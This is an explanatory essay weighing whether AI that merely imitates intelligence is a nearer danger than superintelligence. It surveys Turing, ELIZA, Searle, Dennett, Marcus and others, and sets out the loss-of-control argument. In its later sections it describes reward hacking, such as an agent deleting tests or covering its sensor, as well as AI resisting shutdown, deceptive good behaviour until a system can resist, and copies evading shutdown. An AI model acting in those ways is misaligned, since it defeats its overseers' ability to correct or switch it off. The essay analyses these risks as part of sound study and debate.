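# Whether AI that only imitates intelligence is a more immediate threat than superintelligence

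## What is being compared

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether imitation or superintelligence is the more immediate threat. Some worry more about systems that only sound intelligent. They argue that people trust these systems more than their competence warrants, and that the systems do harm through fraud, error and dependence. Others worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that keeping control of such systems is already the more urgent problem, although nobody has built one yet. A third group thinks it is a mistake to rank the two.

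In this debate, imitation means producing the outward signs of intelligence, such as fluent speech, without the understanding that produces them in people. The dispute is about the missing understanding, since few people doubt that machines can produce the signs. It predates every system now in use, and much of its vocabulary comes from three papers published in 1950, 1966 and 1980.

### Turing, Weizenbaum and Searle

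The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes. Researchers still run versions of the game on language models. Turing meant the game to show that good enough conversation is all the evidence of thought anyone can reasonably demand. Losing would prove little, since a machine might think in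 a way quite unlike a person's. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had objected that a machine might write a sonnet without feeling anything or knowing that it had written one. Turing replied that nobody can inspect another person's thoughts either, and that examiners already use oral questioning to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". If a machine could defend its sonnet line by line, he thought, few people would still call the performance an easy trick.

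Sixteen years later, a program produced some of the signs of understanding by very simple means. In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how his program scanned a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template, and reassembled the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program could pick out "you" and "me", keep whatever stood between them, and print "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works whatever the word in the middle means. Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing" and still seem wise. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, so the apparent intelligence comes from the patient.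 Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum never intended to build a chatbot and made ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a machine. The 1966 paper largely supports this reading, since it sketches experiments on what makes a machine's replies credible.

Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some of ELIZA's users were very hard to convince that it was not human, and he already saw "a certain danger" in how easily a program could create an illusion of understanding. In the best-known case, which his *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) recounts, his secretary typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room, though she had watched him work on the program and knew perfectly well that it was a machine. At the time he told the story as evidence that the program worked. He also mentioned a psychoanalyst, Kenneth Colby, who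 proposed using such programs with real patients. By 1976 he was writing, in a line that Nazzal's *Her Name Was ELIZA* quotes, that brief exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". His book of that year urged people not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts. Writers now call the readiness to credit a program with human qualities the ELIZA effect. Turing's game measures whether people mistake a machine for a person, but the secretary confided in ELIZA without making that mistake, so a label reading "this is a computer" would not have changed much for her.

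In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that something could pass Turing's test and understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape alone. People outside pass in questions about a Chinese story, and he follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English equally well, but he understands those. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because in the Chinese case he runs the program without understanding any Chinese. His target was what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to using computers as tools for studying minds. Some critics answered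 that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole (man, rules and paper) understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he would still not understand the story.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers can never understand language or think. His own conclusion is a little narrower. He argues that no program is enough by itself to produce understanding or thought, though a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. Neither conclusion limits how well a computer could perform, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are flawless and asks only whether there is any understanding behind them.

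### How developers make a language model

The chatbots of the 2020s run on language models, a kind of generative model. Generative models are AI systems that produce text, sound, images or video resembling the data they learned from. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, and usually train it further in later stages. ELIZA followed rules its author wrote by hand, whereas a language model's rules come from training.

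Training begins with pre-training, in which developers use an enormous quantity of human writing to adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the word the human author wrote next. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a model at this stage tends to simply reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful and biased speech. Engineers call it a base model, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) stresses that base models complete text and do not follow instructions. A base model given an exam question may well continue with a second exam question.

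To turn the base model into an assistant, developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses. OpenAI's early assistant InstructGPT learned from roughly 13,000 such demonstrations by human writers; developers now often use millions, some written by other models. Copying good answers does not teach a model which of two answers people would prefer, so developers then use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding results. People rank several of the model's answers to the same request. Asking them to judge every answer would cost too much, so, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgments. The reward model then scores the language model's further attempts, and each adjustment makes high-scoring answers more probable. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from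 human feedback.

Some tasks allow a more objective score. In mathematics a fixed rule can compare the model's output with a reference answer, and in programming a developer can run the code and see whether it works. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) sets out the general objective, which covers both human preferences and checkable results:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

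Here $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $o$ is an answer that the model $\pi_\theta$ generates with its current parameters $\theta$, $r(o)$ is the reward for that answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many questions and answers. Training increases this average. In pre-training the model learned to predict a human author's next word, but here it learns from its own answers, so what it learns depends on which answers earn a reward.

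The remaining step is to connect the model to tools. Software carries out the commands the model writes, such as a web search or a line of code, and adds the results to the text the model uses to produce its next step. Developers also reward models for using tools well, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) notes in its outline of the usual training stages. An agent is a language model with tools and permission to take a series of actions towards a goal. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has read it, whereas a chatbot's mistake generally does harm only if a person acts on it.

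How much of this is literally imitation? Pre-training is, without qualification: the model improves by matching what people wrote. So is the training on demonstrations, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as teaching a model to reproduce prepared answers. Training on preferences fits the word only loosely. The model is no longer copying anyone, but its score depends on how an answer strikes a human judge, and an answer can strike a judge well and be wrong. That is not far from the position of the machine in Turing's game. Where developers reward checkable results, sounding human earns nothing: an ugly calculation that ends in the right number scores, and a graceful one that ends in the wrong number does not. (A check on the final number also lets bad reasoning through if it happens to land in the right place.)

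The name of a training method doesn't reliably show whether it teaches a model to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* describes a procedure that rewards a model for predicting the next segment of ordinary internet text, so it uses reinforcement learning to teach imitation. Training history also cannot settle whether a finished model only imitates. Reinforcement learning normally starts from a model that learned by copying, but children also learn much by copying and come to understand what they copied. Whether current systems can still be described as only imitating depends on what they can do and on what goes on inside them.

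### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A program that outdoes every living mathematician but cannot negotiate a contract or plan a hospital is not a superintelligence.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It can be trivial, as when a programmer asks an agent to make software pass its tests and the agent deletes the tests. "Pursues" describes the system's pattern of behaviour and does not imply that it has wishes or feelings.

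Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. An agent that behaves badly does not meet this definition if its owner can still switch it off. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Writers often conflate superintelligence, misalignment, loss of control and extinction, and much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk is about how these are linked. Loss of control does not require superintelligence, because many copies of a middling system running on computers that nobody can trace would meet the definition. Misalignment does not by itself lead to loss of control, because people can notice misbehaviour and correct it. A system that has escaped control might do serious but limited damage without threatening anyone's survival. An argument that misalignment leads to human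 extinction therefore needs a reason for each step, and a critic who refutes one step has not shown that the earlier ones fail.

### Three meanings of "more immediate"

The word "immediate" causes at least as much confusion as "intelligence". A threat may be more immediate because it is already doing harm, because it is likely to do grave harm soonest, or because it most needs action now. That need depends on how long a remedy takes, whether people can undo the damage, and how much extra time or money would achieve.

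A town might have a contaminated well, a weak bridge and an ageing dam. Only the well is doing harm today, giving a few residents a stomach illness every week. The bridge threatens grave harm soonest, because engineers expect the spring flood to bring it down in six months, but the council can close it in an afternoon at any time before then. The dam should hold for ten years, but a replacement takes ten years to build, so work on it has to start this week. Three councillors could agree on all these facts and still each call a different threat the most immediate.

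A count of this year's victims of AI-assisted fraud shows that imitation is already doing harm, but not what will do grave harm soonest or where further effort should go. An argument that losing control of AI would be far worse than any fraud doesn't show that it will happen soon or that anyone can usefully act against it today. Even a sound forecast that loss of control is years away wouldn't show that preparation can wait, because preparation might take longer than that.

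## The view that convincing imitation is the nearer danger

People who fear imitation more than superintelligence seldom set out their reasoning in steps, and they do not all fear the same thing. Most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. When people meet fluent, responsive language, they infer that whatever produced it understands what it is talking about.
2. Because of that inference, they trust AI systems more than the systems' competence warrants, and often give them access to money, records or machinery as well.
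3. Some of these systems then fail in ways that the trust made no allowance for, and some people deliberately exploit the trust.
4. All this can happen with AI as it already is, whereas a takeover by superintelligence needs further advances that may be a long way off.

Therefore convincing imitation is the nearer danger.

The argument holds even if present systems understand a good deal, because they will still do harm if people credit them with understanding more than they do. It doesn't establish how bad that harm will be, so someone could accept all four premises and still put most of the available money into preventing a takeover. Its defenders usually add either that the harm could be very grave or that a takeover is unlikely.

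### Dennett's warnings

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made versions of this argument for most of a decade. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) compared the story of machines outgrowing their makers and taking over to an urban legend, possible in principle and enjoyably frightening. He wrote that the real danger was "basically clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He thought this could happen without further breakthroughs, because each step towards it makes sense at the time. Nobody does long sums on paper when they have a calculator, and a doctor who overrules a diagnostic program with a better record than any human risks a malpractice suit.

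This view combines two worries, and only the first is about imitation. People may trust a machine that can't do the job, or they may rely on a competent machine and gradually lose the ability to manage without it. Dennett's example of the doctor illustrates the second worry, so it doesn't depend on Premise 1. The doctor has judged the program correctly, and the trouble starts only if it stops working after doctors have forgotten how to diagnose.

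Dennett's book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017) ends with the same warning. According to The Economist's *How humans became intelligent*, he doubted that computers would soon develop genuine comprehension, because they lack the autonomy and social practices that nurtured it in people. *What Happens When Machines Become Smarter than People?* (Maden, 2024) quotes some of the book's remedies. Dennett wanted people to ridicule needlessly human touches in software, such as perky voices and canned asides, and he wanted jail for anyone who creates or uses an AI that impersonates a human.

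In the Wired essay *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, Dennett (2019) wrote that the chief danger of existing AI was that people might mistake it for strong AI, by which he meant general artificial intelligence. He held that anyone who encourages people to trust a system more than it deserves should be legally accountable. He also suggested licensing the operators of such systems, as governments license pharmacists and crane operators, and imagined a reverse Turing test in which the judge must be able to find the gaps in the system before getting a licence.

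By May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Dennett was far more alarmed. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called AI systems that pass as human "counterfeit people" and described them as the most dangerous artefacts in human history. His argument was roughly that people can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, so companies and governments that own counterfeit people can hold the public's attention, play on its fears, and talk citizens into policies that leave them still easier to manipulate. Other citizens will stop paying attention. Democracy depends on informed consent, so in his view it fails either way. Even if people learn to spot the fakes, he warned, having to check everyone they meet online will greatly reduce trust.

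Dennett wanted governments to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them on. AI output would carry a watermark, like the anti-copying pattern on most banknotes, and phones and televisions would warn their owners when they detected it. Anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties". Developers would be liable for any misuse of their products. *Counterfeit digital persons* (Schliesser, 2023) quotes a further line in which he asks for strict liability, which requires no proof of negligence or bad intent.

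These measures cover only part of the problem Dennett had described before. Like Weizenbaum's secretary, somebody who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot usually knows that it is a machine, so a watermark would not help. Dennett's 2019 proposal to penalise overselling fits that case much better. In 2019 he had also described AI systems as "helpless by themselves", a phrase he borrowed from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. By 2023, however, he shared at least one fear with the people he had accused of spreading an urban legend. He wrote in the Atlantic essay that losing control of counterfeit people was a real possibility because, unlike nuclear bombs, "these weapons can reproduce".

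### Objections to Dennett

Several readers answered that the harms on Dennett's list do not need AI. A commenter under a post by Schliesser, a philosopher who had commented on Dennett's draft, pointed out that human fraudsters already manipulate lonely people on dating apps and human broadcasters lie about politics. Schliesser noted that critics were complaining about powerful people's control of public attention a century ago. Societies also have defences. Politicians still vote and couples still marry in person, and banks have long experience of identity thieves. Schliesser also doubted the comparison with money. On his account, rulers punished counterfeiters savagely mainly because forgery threatened their power, and the penalties eased once parliaments took over. He thought the danger was real, but he worried that governments frightened of deception would overreact and build a surveillance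 society to prevent it.

*Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, replies that although powerful people could always recruit crowds of humans to deceive others, AI gives them much more control over the crowd and lets them enlarge it at will. The objection therefore counts against the idea that counterfeit people are a new kind of danger, but it leaves open whether such deception will become far more common. Only figures on fraud and impersonation can show that. The post also speculates that educated people dislike the technology because it erodes their advantage at work. That may be true, but it would explain their fear without showing it to be mistaken, and the post concedes that Dennett's other concerns still stand.

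Another objection came from people who knew Dennett's philosophy of mind. He had argued since 1971 that we often understand things by taking the "intentional stance" towards them, which means predicting what they will do by supposing that they have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. On his theory, if that supposition works well enough, the thing really does have beliefs. One commenter on Daily Nous therefore wondered what Dennett could say to a person who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as real. If the stance works on a chatbot, it is unclear what makes the chatbot counterfeit.

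Philosophical Disquisitions offers three answers. The first is that treating a chatbot as a believer works in some settings and breaks down in others, so a difference from people remains. This answer gets weaker as the models improve. The second is stronger. It holds that being a person takes more than having beliefs, and may require sentience or a sense of oneself as continuing through time. Schliesser also relies on this point, arguing that not every intentional system is a person even though every person is an intentional system. The third answer is that a government with an army of obedient speakers would be dangerous even if every speaker were a real human being. Dennett's fear would then remain justified, but the word "counterfeit" would be unnecessary, because the harm would come from whoever commands the speakers.

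### Unreliable systems with access to the world

While Dennett was mostly concerned with what people believe about AI, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, was more concerned with what they let it do. He signed a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, that asked developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. He signed even though he thought language models were a detour from the route to human-level AI. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he explained that his near-term worry was "Mediocre AI" rather than superintelligent machines. He used the term for AI that is unreliable but widely used and given access to the world.

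Marcus argued that the critical factor is power, which often amounts to access. A person of modest intelligence could destroy the world if given the nuclear codes. He pointed to Adept, a company that had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, despite their tendency to make things up. He also cited a warning from the European police agency Europol that language models would make online fraud faster, more convincing and much larger in scale. He admitted that nobody knew how likely the worst outcomes were and declined to rank his own fears above other people's.

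The nuclear example depends on somebody handing over the codes. Marcus generally treats access as something that people grant, which was a fair description of the systems of 2023. A sufficiently capable system might gain access without being given it, by breaking into a computer or persuading a guard. Intelligence would then be a means to power, and it would be hard to say which was the critical variable.

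Andrew Rogoyski, who helped to set up an AI institute at the University of Surrey, made a similar case in September 2026 in Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*. He worries most about "incomplete intelligences", systems that pursue narrow objectives and have both agency and access to critical infrastructure. They may do harm because they lack the understanding to avoid it. He gives priority to cyber disruption and economic upheaval. He imagines cyber disruption worse than that caused by WannaCry, the malware that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. He expects the damage to be enormous but not to threaten human survival, partly because much of the world is only loosely connected to AI or even to the internet.

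The economic hazard follows the numbered argument almost step by step. Executives see an impressive demonstration, mistake fluent output for dependable work, and dismiss staff whose work AI cannot yet do. The company then discovers that the staff knew things nobody had written down. This is plausible, but Rogoyski names no company where it has happened, so it remains a forecast. He also chooses a poor example of incomplete intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paper clips and converts the whole Earth into them. A machine that could do that would be extremely competent, even if its goal were foolish, and people who fear superintelligence use the same example.

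### Present harms that do not depend on misplaced trust

The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who described a language model as a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. The four departed from the numbered argument when they replied to the pause letter at the end of March 2023. They said that the letter's imagined future risks distracted from harm already under way, which came from what people and companies do with automated systems. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data, label synthetic media and answer for their products' output.

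Synthetic media does harm partly by fooling people. A poorly paid worker who labels training data, however, is harmed whether or not anyone overestimates the finished model, and so is an illustrator whose pictures a company took without asking. The paper shares the conclusion that present harms come first, but much of its argument would hold even if every user judged AI's competence perfectly.

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as "normal technology". They mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, may transform the economy, but over decades, and that people can and should stay in control of it. If that is right, they argue, large social harms short of catastrophe matter far more than an AI takeover. These include entrenched discrimination, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance,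 the decline of the free press and the erosion of social trust. Such harms arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies society's existing weaknesses.

People sometimes quote this claim without its condition. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly and escape human control rejects that condition, and so has no reason yet to accept the ranking that follows from it. To persuade that person, Narayanan and Kapoor need an independent reason to think that AI will spread slowly and stay under control, and their main one concerns how organisations adopt technology.

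### Do unreliable systems get important jobs?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a system has to prove reliable on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make consequential ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paper clips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it, and nobody will put it in charge of a factory. A system that takes its orders too literally should therefore fail long before it has the power to do something catastrophic.

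They support this with evidence that adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about fifty uses of algorithms to make decisions about individuals, such as by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Even generative AI, which 40 per cent of American adults were using in August 2024, was used for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Electricity took nearly forty years to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it.

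The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, answered in mid-2025. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the authors reply that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones set the pace. They cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year. Most of these people did not wait for an institution to approve anything. They opened a website. The authors add that AI companies, politicians' offices and the armed forces matter more than hospitals, and that the American defence department had just signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI developers. (Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.)

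The two sides are partly measuring different things. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether a treatment plan has any obvious flaws is using AI for a clinical decision but still making the decision. A survey that counts such doctors is therefore weak evidence of how much authority AI has. Still, the hospital never tested the chatbot for that purpose, and the early trials that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on did not happen in this case. If doctors slowly come to depend on the answers, the chatbot will have gained authority without anybody deciding to give it any.

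One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples also counts against them. The American health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's internal checks, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already identified. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are cautious, but it also shows a bad system passing its early tests and reaching patients. Their account of self-driving cars has the same problem, because the less careful companies suffered commercially only after they had put cars on public roads.

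If true, the claim about early tests would weaken the case for fearing imitation as well as superintelligence. Mediocre AI is dangerous only if people give unreliable systems access to important things, and Rogoyski's incomplete intelligences have to reach critical infrastructure before they can damage it. If organisations reliably refuse such access until a system has proved itself, both warnings are much weaker. Marcus and Rogoyski have to agree with the AI Futures Project on this point, although they disagree with it about nearly everything else. Executives who dismiss staff after watching a demonstration are the bold adopters that the project describes.

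Criminals can deliberately abuse AI even when it is unreliable. A hospital cannot use a tool that is wrong one time in ten, but a fraudster can send ten thousand messages and profit from the few that work. So even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about cautious institutions, they have answered only the half of premise 3 that concerns accidental failure. They accept that this caution does not prevent misuse, and put their hopes in defences such as email filters and staff training.

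### Can people switch it off?

Rogoyski also argues in Live Science that a takeover is unlikely because AI depends on electricity, cooling, specialised chips, networks and technicians. Cutting off the power or the supply of chips would, "in most scenarios", stop a hostile machine. He adds that a real superintelligence might realise that destroying the industry that keeps it running would be self-defeating. The biologist Mark Pagel (2015), in *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm*, argued that machines would have no motive to resist anyway, because self-interest belongs to things that want to stay alive or reproduce, and computers do not mind being switched off.

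Rogoyski is right that somebody could cut the power to most existing systems, but they would first have to know that it needed cutting. Rogoyski himself worries about advanced AI systems hacking organisations, and such an attack could be over before the system's owner works out which machine was responsible. Cutting the power then would prevent further attacks but would not undo the first.

A more capable system could delay discovery by behaving well until it could resist being shut down. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix. They may be right, but safety would then depend on detection, because nobody would try to shut down a system without knowing it was deceptive. Copies would also make shutdown harder. Dennett observed in 2019 that dismantling an AI does not kill it if its software survives elsewhere, and cutting the power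 to one building achieves little if nobody knows where the other copies are running.

Rogoyski's point about self-defeat is less reassuring than he suggests. A system that depended on human technicians would have a reason to keep them alive only for as long as it needed them, and he says himself that the dependence holds "at least for the foreseeable future". Pagel's point also fails, because a machine could act to prevent being switched off without fearing it, if it was pursuing a goal it could not achieve while off. These arguments show that the off switch becomes less dependable as systems become more capable, though not that any present system could stop a determined owner from switching it off.

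Switching AI off also becomes less dependable as people come to rely on it, and on this point the numbered argument weakens Rogoyski's case. Dennett warned in 2015 that if the internet crashed, panic could destroy society within days, even though the internet has no hostile intentions and anyone can unplug a router. If premise 2 is right about how readily hospitals, banks and power companies will hand important work to AI, then cutting the power will hurt the people who cut it, and they will hesitate. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work would have to close if it switched off its AI.

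## The view that superintelligence is already the more urgent danger

The people who most fear superintelligence call the danger urgent because they expect a much more capable system to resist control and think preparing for one will take longer than most people assume. Few of them believe that a current AI system could stop a determined owner from switching it off.

### The argument for loss of control

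Writers put the argument in different ways, but most versions contain these claims:

1. AI systems can become more capable than people.
2. A highly capable system could have almost any goal.
3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from switching it off.
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goal its developers intended.
5. People may never recover from losing control of such a system, even once.

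Therefore anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods risks a permanent disaster.

The first claim requires only that human ability is not a ceiling. Chess programs passed it long ago in their own narrow field, and it would be odd if the human brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on food, were the upper limit for everything else. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) answers Pinker, a psychologist who doubts the claim because he thinks intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. Even if Pinker is right, the danger could come from a system that outperforms every human at a few particular skills, such as hacking and planning. According to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, similarly wrote in September 2026 that an AI system could be dangerous without outperforming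 people in every field.

Nick Bostrom, who devised the paper-clip thought experiment, defended the second claim in 2012. He argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system could have goals that people find pointless or horrible. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) disagrees. He thinks that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and he worries much more about people using AI to harm each other. But a torturer can understand suffering very well without caring about the victim, and Franzen needs some further reason to think that a machine that understood human values would share them. He adds that people could fight back with equally powerful AI systems that were on their side. That would help only if developers had aligned those systems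 after failing to align the first one.

The third claim is usually called instrumental convergence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Bostrom's statement that some intermediate aims would improve a system's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent systems will therefore probably pursue them. Money, computing power and continued operation are obvious candidates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's best-known example is a robot that guards its off switch so that it can finish fetching the coffee.

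Training can go wrong in at least two ways. One is that developers may reward the wrong thing. Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible, and the system giving everyone tumours so that it can run its trials sooner. Thorstad lists real cases on a much smaller scale, including a simulated agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another is that a system may learn the wrong goal even when developers reward the right thing. One system learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When placed in an environment full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

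Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this claim central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and it produced people who like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Nobody who knew only what natural selection favoured would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a trained superintelligence's preferences to differ from its developers' intentions just as strangely, with far worse results.

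People who hold this view also rely heavily on the claim that developers would get no second chance if a superintelligence escaped. Engineers normally make a technology safe by studying its failures, and aircraft are safe partly because investigators have examined so many crashes. Developers can test their methods on systems too weak to escape, but the same methods must then work the first time on a system that could. If the escaped system did only limited damage, people could still learn from the failure.

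### Why a future event can be urgent now

The argument so far gives no date. People who call superintelligence urgent add a simple subtraction:

$$\text{latest safe start}=\text{arrival date}-\text{preparation time}$$

Suppose that superintelligence will arrive in 2034, and that people need ten years to learn how to control it and to make every developer apply what they have learned. Work had to begin in 2024. In 2026 it is two years late, although the danger itself is still eight years off. This is the same reasoning that made the ageing dam urgent before it showed a crack. Other estimates give these starting dates:

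| Arrival of superintelligence | 5 years of preparation | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2024 | 2019 | 2014 |
| 2034 | 2029 | 2024 | 2019 |
| 2044 | 2039 | 2034 | 2029 |

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2044 and thinks ten years is enough time to prepare can wait until 2034 to start, but for someone who expects it in 2029, the latest start date has already passed under every estimate in the table.

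Most of the public argument is about when superintelligence will arrive, but a five-year error in estimating how long preparation will take matters as much as a five-year error in the arrival date. Preparation time may be even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Outlook India reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to do so and was not clearly on track to get one. Part of the preparation is also political. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

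Amodei doubts the subtraction's assumption that people can usefully start whenever they like. He thought the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to show the problems that mattered. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares studying those early models to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Amodei now regards current models as an excellent source of evidence, and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would spend the time on alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), among other things.

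If Amodei is right, an early start is sometimes not enough. In the 2034 example, the last four years of work might require models that won't exist until 2032. That work would then finish in 2036, two years too late, even if everything else began in 2024. The only remedy would be to delay superintelligence by two years, and the delay would have to come after 2032, because an earlier slowdown would also postpone the models that researchers need to study. So Amodei can consistently reject a pause in 2023 and ask for a slowdown in 2026, if he is right about what researchers can learn from today's models.

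None of this shows that superintelligence is coming or that it would be dangerous. The same subtraction would make it urgent to prepare for an alien invasion in 2034, if there were any reason to expect one. The argument also doesn't make fraud less urgent, except where the two problems compete for the same money and people.

### Who holds the view in 2026

Some of these people expect a catastrophe, and others think only that one is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares expect one if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present techniques. They want governments to stop everyone from building it.

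Modest disagreements about the steps of the argument can produce this large disagreement about the conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose version Thorstad sets out, divides the argument into six claims about the period to 2070. Powerful AI agents will become feasible; people will have strong incentives to build them; aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways; this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true, so the six can be multiplied. Someone who gives each claim 90 per cent arrives at about 53 per cent. Someone who gives each claim 60 per cent, and so thinks every single step more likely than not, arrives at less than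 5 per cent. (Neither figure includes catastrophes that come about in some other way.)

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, have warned publicly about existential risk since 2023. Hinton left Google that year to speak freely, and in December 2024 he put the chance of human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. Hubinger's figure, in a September 2026 post, was more than 10 per cent within the next decade. He gave it as his own view, not Anthropic's, and, as Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out, he said that the risk from current models was low. "More than 10 per cent" does not show how much higher his actual estimate is.

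Hubinger was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which again is a claim about what could happen. He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must reach superintelligence first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he wanted researchers to demand different conditions, and that he thought slowing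 the race might take pacing agreements between rival companies or a temporary ban on some advances.

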